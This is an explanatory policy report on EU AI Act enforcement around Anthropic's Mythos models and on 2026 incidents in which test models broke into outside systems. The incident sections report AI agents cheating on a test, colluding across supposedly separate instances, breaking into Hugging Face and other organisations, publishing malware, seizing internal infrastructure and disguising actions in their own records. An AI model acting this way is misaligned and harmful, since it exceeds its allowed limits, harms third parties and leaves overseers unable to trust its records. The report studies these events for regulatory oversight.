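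CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before release. That argument is convincing for the weeks when only Anthropic's staff used the model. It seems weaker for Project Glasswing, because the partners used the model to secure products that millions of people depend on.

The Commission's case became much stronger a week later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking. It also gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same model with different restrictions. Versions from one pre-training run count as one model, so if Anthropic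 sold Fable 5 in the EU, Mythos 5 would seem to have been on the EU market too, even if no European customer could get it.

### Notification, Model Report and other channels

CMS had little doubt that Mythos Preview was a model with systemic risk. Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available, but it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class at scale. If it planned to sell in the EU any version from the same pre-training run, it probably had to notify the Commission before or during training, months before the announcement.

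Neither Anthropic nor the Commission seems to have said publicly whether Anthropic sent a notification or a Model Report. Both documents are normally confidential, so this silence is weak evidence either way. The system card shows that Anthropic had much of the material for a Model Report, including outside groups' tests for the four risks that every Model Report must cover. But it does not show that the Office received the fuller, unredacted report.

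| Channel | When it could apply to Mythos | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Once Anthropic planned an EU release and expected to pass the compute threshold | Nothing |
| Model Report | By the time the model was on the EU market | Nothing |
| Meetings under the Code | Since August 2025 | The Commission received information and briefings by early May |
| Qualified alert | From 1 June, when the Commission announced the scientific panel | No sign of an alert |
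| Request for information or evaluation | From 2 August | No confirmed use for Mythos |

Informal contact with Anthropic was the only channel that visibly worked, and it depended on what the company was willing to share. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic told the Office about Mythos before it told the press.

### The June offer and the American ban

Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and request access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

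The Commission was more cautious in public. Regnier, quoted on 1 June, welcomed progress on "potential future access" (Foo, 2026, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*). An ENISA source said that nothing was confirmed yet (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The two parties still had to agree on how to keep the access secure on the European side.

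In June, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine reports that Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports the Commission's objection. By 27 June, Anthropic had permission to restore Mythos 5 for some American users, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026).

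The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

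### What ENISA received

On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The announcement came five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) points out, three months after selected partners received Mythos 5. The day before Regnier spoke, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a test.

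ENISA could use the model only for defensive purposes and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because refusals can hide a model's abilities.

ENISA may since have gained access to Mythos 5.1. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that members of Project Glasswing would move to a new access tier that includes this model and future ones. Techzine counts ENISA among the members, but there seems to be no public confirmation that the agency has used Mythos 5.1.

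ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office, helps Europe defend its networks, while the Office has to judge whether Anthropic complies with the Act. ENISA's findings could reach the Office's staff, but the terms for sharing them are not public. There is no public evidence that the Office itself has tested Mythos.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached ENISA much faster. OpenAI released it on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web. Even under this quick, voluntary arrangement, ENISA seems to have received the model only after its release. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency had previously received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

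### What the Commission could have compelled

From 2 August, the Commission could have demanded Anthropic's test records and access to the model, and could have fined the company for refusing. The general release of Fable 5 would have made it hard for Anthropic to argue that the underlying model was still in development.

The Commission does not seem to have used these powers to get Mythos 5 for ENISA. Regnier credited "constructive engagement". The Next Web presents the case as an early application of Article 55 of the Act, but the power to evaluate models comes from Article 92. Anthropic may have agreed because it knew the Commission could now insist, or because the American restrictions had eased, and the timing fits both explanations.

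Even if the Commission's powers had applied in April, they might not have solved the problem. Anthropic could have argued that Mythos Preview was not on the EU market, and the Commission would have had to win that argument before it could test the model. If the powers had applied during the export ban in June, an order to let EU officials use the model could have forced Anthropic to choose between a European fine and breaking American law.

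### What officials and lawmakers concluded

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) mostly treated the dispute as a sign of dependence on the United States. The Next Web reported that 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen in May to say that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and to call for ENISA to get access. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French liberal, told Schaefer that Europe could not claim autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

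Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* describes a debate on 19 May in which the main groups called for European models and a strategy for AI-powered attacks. Leïla Chaibi of The Left argued that European legislation was insufficient. Virkkunen replied that the EU already had the legal tools but had to implement them fully. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, agreed that existing law mostly covered the problem. Farrell wanted to require official approval before models with systemic risk were released.

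Virkkunen is right about the power to examine a model already on the market. Farrell's proposal addresses a different weakness: a developer can decide on its own when to release a model and who gets it first. Requiring approval would give the Office time to test a model before its European launch. But it might not have helped with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering elsewhere while the Commission considered it unavailable in the EU.

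Anthropic declined an invitation to the Parliament's hearing in May, citing short notice. It sent a member of its technical staff to another hearing on 14 July, although the committee had asked for the company's head of public policy. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* quotes the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak's conclusion that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe". Anthropic's representative described the company's talks with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA as constructive.

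Some officials thought the focus on a single model was a mistake. At the May hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already using less sophisticated models to repair flaws and that the new models were "not security's doomsday". In June, Regnier stressed that Mythos was not a one-off and that more powerful models were coming.

The Commission and ENISA have therefore started work on a blueprint for access to advanced models. According to Techzine, it includes a secure testing platform, which they are developing with the Commission's Joint Research Centre and plan to have ready by the end of 2026. The platform could shorten future negotiations, since Anthropic and the EU had to work out how to make ENISA's access secure, but it would not have helped while the American ban was in force.

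## How did the Office learn that models under test had broken into other companies' systems?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, but by then the attack on Hugging Face was over and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents was about three months old.

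### What happened

Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. They ran the tests without some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The tests were supposed to stay inside closed environments.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test, and obtained login credentials and some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was already selling, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's technical report, one Sol agent ran its own code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied private data.

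Outside researchers checked part of this account. Three people spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and its response to the incident was outside their remit, so they could not confirm when OpenAI first understood the problem.

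They also found that some agents had learned to disguise their actions in their own records. They saw this in about 7% of the records they checked, always on a small scale. If the AI Office asks a company for such records, it may have to compare them with other evidence, such as network logs from the affected organisation.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

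Five random samples, the minimum in a Model Report, would have had about a 1 in 4,700 chance of including one of these six runs. Even 1,000 samples would have had about a 4% chance.

### Two timelines

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Company discovers them | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23 and 24 July |
| Company informs those affected | 20 July | 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three |
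| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |
| First known contact with the Commission about them | Before the disclosure, so probably 20 or 21 July | Before the disclosure, so between 23 and 30 July |
| Formal request for information | Reported on 14 October | Reported on 14 October |
| Formal investigation | Not opened by early December | Not opened by early December |

In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission about the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". The official gave no dates, so the dates of first contact are inferred. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July and announced the link the next day, so it can have given the Commission only a day or so of notice. Anthropic could have given up to a week.

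Part of the first incident was already public. Hugging Face had detected the intruder, stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. For several days afterwards, neither OpenAI nor the Commission seems to have known that OpenAI's models were responsible.

### Incident report, informal contact or the press?

The Commission most likely learned of the break-ins through informal contact. The official said the Commission was in contact with both companies, expected more information from them, and would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". That sounds more like a briefing than a serious incident report, although a company could also have filed a report. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed such a report about a German wiki, but it does not seem to have confirmed any about Hugging Face or Anthropic's three incidents.

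Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, gave a different account. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, published three days before the official spoke, quotes him on the OpenAI incident: "We learned of it from a corporate blog." Both statements can be true if by "we" Benifei meant members of the Parliament, since the Commission may have known a day earlier without telling them.

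If the break-ins counted as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code of Practice, the companies had five days from discovery to report them, which gave OpenAI until about 25 July and Anthropic until 28 or 29 July. OpenAI's briefing came within that time, and Anthropic's may have. It is less clear whether the Act itself required a report, because that depends on the harm, and neither company has published enough detail about the stolen data to tell.

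The Office heard about Anthropic's incidents largely because OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to start its review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything, so without the review they could not have complained, and Anthropic would have had nothing to report. A duty to report incidents is therefore of little use unless someone reads the test records.

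### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of these signs and failed to act on them. The technical report gives the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to.
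- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that uncovered the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July alert did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. So even an honest company in close contact with the Office might not have mentioned it. An engineer who saw what was happening in May could have reported it through the Office's Whistleblower Tool, but would have had to recognise the danger before the people in charge did.

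As far as is publicly known, the Office did not hear about the alert of 27 June. The May and June events were mostly near misses, which companies do not have to report separately. If the Office had heard about the alert, it would have had two weeks to act before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It could not yet have demanded documents, but it could have asked OpenAI why the test was still running.

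The incidents involved cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that every Model Report must cover. The earlier signs would therefore have helped an official assess OpenAI's next model, even if nobody outside the company had been harmed.

### From talks to formal requests

When the officials spoke on 31 July, the Commission could not yet demand answers, a power it gained on 2 August. It first relied on information the companies gave voluntarily. On 24 August it sent requests to developers of the most advanced models that included questions about security, but these were part of a wider round and do not seem to have been specifically about the break-ins.

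On 7 September, MLex (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the incidents and was in contact with the companies and ENISA. By then, OpenAI had published its technical report and METR its findings, so the Office had much more to compare with what the companies had told it.

On 9 October, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the Office's first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as adding that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

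She did not name OpenAI or Anthropic on either occasion, and the subjects she listed match those of the August requests. The link to the break-ins comes from Euronews, which reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the Office found the documents the companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient, then sent them requests for information.

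The date of these requests is not public, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) places them in October. The scientific panel contributed questions to requests for the two companies after its special meeting on 9 October. If those were the requests that Euronews described, the Office probably sent them within five days after the meeting. That would be about 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and ten weeks after the Commission gained the power to send them.

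Some of this delay is understandable, because OpenAI did not publish its full report until late August and the Office needed to know what was missing from it. But the Office could have sent a short request in early August asking the companies to preserve their records and list every model involved. Instead, it seems to have waited until it had read what they chose to provide.

The Commission's staff asked for more detail about the breaches and wanted to know whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The second question matters legally as well as practically, because the Act concerns systemic risks at EU level and the models also entered the systems of organisations other than Hugging Face.

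In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So "investigating" in the October reports probably meant that officials were looking into the incidents, not that the Commission had opened a formal case.

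Opening a case would be a step towards a possible fine, but the Office does not have to open one before asking more questions or requesting access to a model. Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This seems to contradict Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. His claim is more convincing in practice, because withdrawing a research model that was never for sale would achieve nothing.

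### Does the Act apply to a model under test?

The companies' strongest defence is Article 2(8), which says the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" involving a model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has a similar exclusion. On this reading, a company has no duties under the Act when a model it has not released breaks out of a test.

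Article 2(8) requires such research to comply with other EU law, so the exclusion does not make hacking lawful. Police and data protection authorities could still investigate a break-in, but they would be looking for a crime or a leak of personal data and might not ask what the model could do next.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Companies need to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and they may test less thoroughly and be less open if every accident could lead to a fine. METR's investigators acknowledged a similar concern that their own critical reports might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident.

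The case for applying the Act starts with Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. Under the Act's preamble, providers should evaluate such models before their first release and take measures throughout their life, which begins at the start of pre-training according to the guidelines. The rule on early notification also supports this reading.

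A company could reply that "development" refers to risks that arise in training but remain in the finished product. For example, someone might tamper with the training data so that a model later helps a particular attacker. Under this reading, the provider would have to review its training when it released the model, but would have no obligations over an accident during the training itself. This reading gives the word a meaning, but it fits less well with a duty to notify the Commission early.

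Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Article 2(8) partly supports him, because it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend to test their models on other companies' systems. The Commission would have to argue that the conditions became real once the models reached those systems, regardless of what the companies had planned.

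The Commission has also told MLex that internal use, such as the companies' testing, might count as placing a model on the market. It plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act should be sufficient for advanced models, but would need updating if the exclusion turned out to cover models that escape from tests.

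### A released model

The dispute matters least for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the exclusion covers activity before a model's release and OpenAI was already selling a version of Sol. If OpenAI sold that version in the EU, the Act applied to Sol under either reading, even during internal testing.

Under the guidelines, a model with some safeguards removed still counts as the same model, because removing a filter does not require a new pre-training run. OpenAI could argue that the tested version, which had fewer safeguards, was a separate research model. But treating both versions as one model seems reasonable, because otherwise a company could temporarily take a model out of the Act's reach by switching off its safeguards.

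It is harder to tell whether the exclusion covers the test in which Mythos 5 attacked other systems, because Anthropic has not published the test's date. Anthropic supplied the model to selected organisations from 9 June. If the test took place in May, a company relying on the exclusion could argue that the Act did not apply. That argument would fail for a test in July if Mythos 5 or Fable 5 was on the EU market by then. The same question arises for Opus 4.7. The Office could ask Anthropic for the dates.

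Because these models have been released, the Commission can act without settling the whole dispute. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could make that case about Sol, for example by asking whether OpenAI had considered that a model already on sale might attack outsiders during a test. It could then examine the testing environment that Sol shared with the research model.

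### An unreleased model

Under the broad exclusion, a company testing a model that it plans to release in the EU doesn't have to tell the Office anything about the test until release. If its duties instead cover the model's whole life, it must already be assessing the risks, and a signatory of the Code would have to report a serious incident.

OpenAI's report contains a possible example. On 19 July, agents using another internal model gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. That model was not meant for release and was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. It belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, but OpenAI describes the two as distinct models with different post-training, the later training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

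This wording leaves open whether the two models came from the same pre-training run, and only OpenAI has the technical records needed to tell. If they did, the Commission could treat them as one model, and the incident on 19 July, more than six weeks before Astra's release, would be evidence about Astra. Otherwise, the Commission would have to show some other way that the incident mattered for Astra.

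For models on their way to the market, the whole-life reading seems better. It gives effect to the duties that clearly start before release, and it still lets a company do research freely as long as it manages the most serious risks. But Article 2(8) is broadly worded, and the Court of Justice might read it literally and leave lawmakers to change it.

### A model used only inside the company

The Act is hardest to apply to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used the model, for internal research, and that it was never intended for the public. The broad exclusion would therefore cover it for as long as it existed.

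Even the whole-life reading may not help, because the definition of a provider and the notification duty both depend on a release in the EU. If a company never plans to sell a model, it is hard to say when its duties as that model's provider would begin.

The Commission's suggestion about internal use could close part of this gap. A model used internally to handle customer support would probably count as released. A prototype that a few researchers were testing would probably count only if the Commission could show that the break-in affected the rights of people in the EU, for example by exposing their data.

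OpenAI would also have a good answer to that argument, since it did not supply its prototype to anyone. Even if the argument succeeded, the Office would get no early warning, because the Act would apply to the model only once it had caused harm.

The following table compares the results, assuming that the company is already a provider in the EU.

| Model | If the exclusion covers all testing before release | If duties cover the model's whole life |
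|---|---|---|
| Already released in the EU | The Act applies, including to internal tests | The Act applies, including to internal tests |
| Planned for release in the EU | The Act applies from release | The Act applies from the start of large-scale pre-training |
| Used only inside the company | The Act does not apply unless the internal use counts as release | Doubtful unless the internal use counts as release |

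### What the Office could learn under each reading

Suppose a signatory starts testing a new model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 June. On 10 March, the model breaks into a hosting company and steals its customers' data. The signatory discovers this on 15 March.

If the Act applies during testing, the Office should receive a first report by 20 March, more than ten weeks before the release. It could ask for the test records, request access to the model and find out whether the developer had fixed the cause. If the exclusion applies, the Act does not require the developer to report, though it may still honour its commitments under the Code. The hosting company might tell a national authority about the theft, but it would probably not know that an unreleased AI model was responsible.

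Under the broad exclusion, the Office could still ask the developer about models it already sells. Questions about how the developer isolates its tests and who reads the alerts would reveal weaknesses that also affect its next model. But the developer could refuse to hand over the next model's test results, so the Office would learn more about how the developer runs its tests than about the model itself.

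Under either reading, a lot depends on whether the company intends to release the model. OpenAI (2026) first described its more capable model as "pre-release", then wrote a week later that it was an internal prototype never intended for the public. The change may have been a correction, but outsiders could not check the new description, and it moved the model from the category where the Commission has a good argument to the one where its argument is weakest.

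A company may also not have decided yet whether to sell a model. Developers often train several versions and choose one to sell after seeing the results, so a research version could later become a product. The Commission could limit this uncertainty by applying its existing definition of a model. If a company expects to release in the EU any version from a pre-training run, its duties would cover every version from that run, including those it keeps for itself. A prototype that the company never plans to sell would still fall outside that rule if it came from a separate run.
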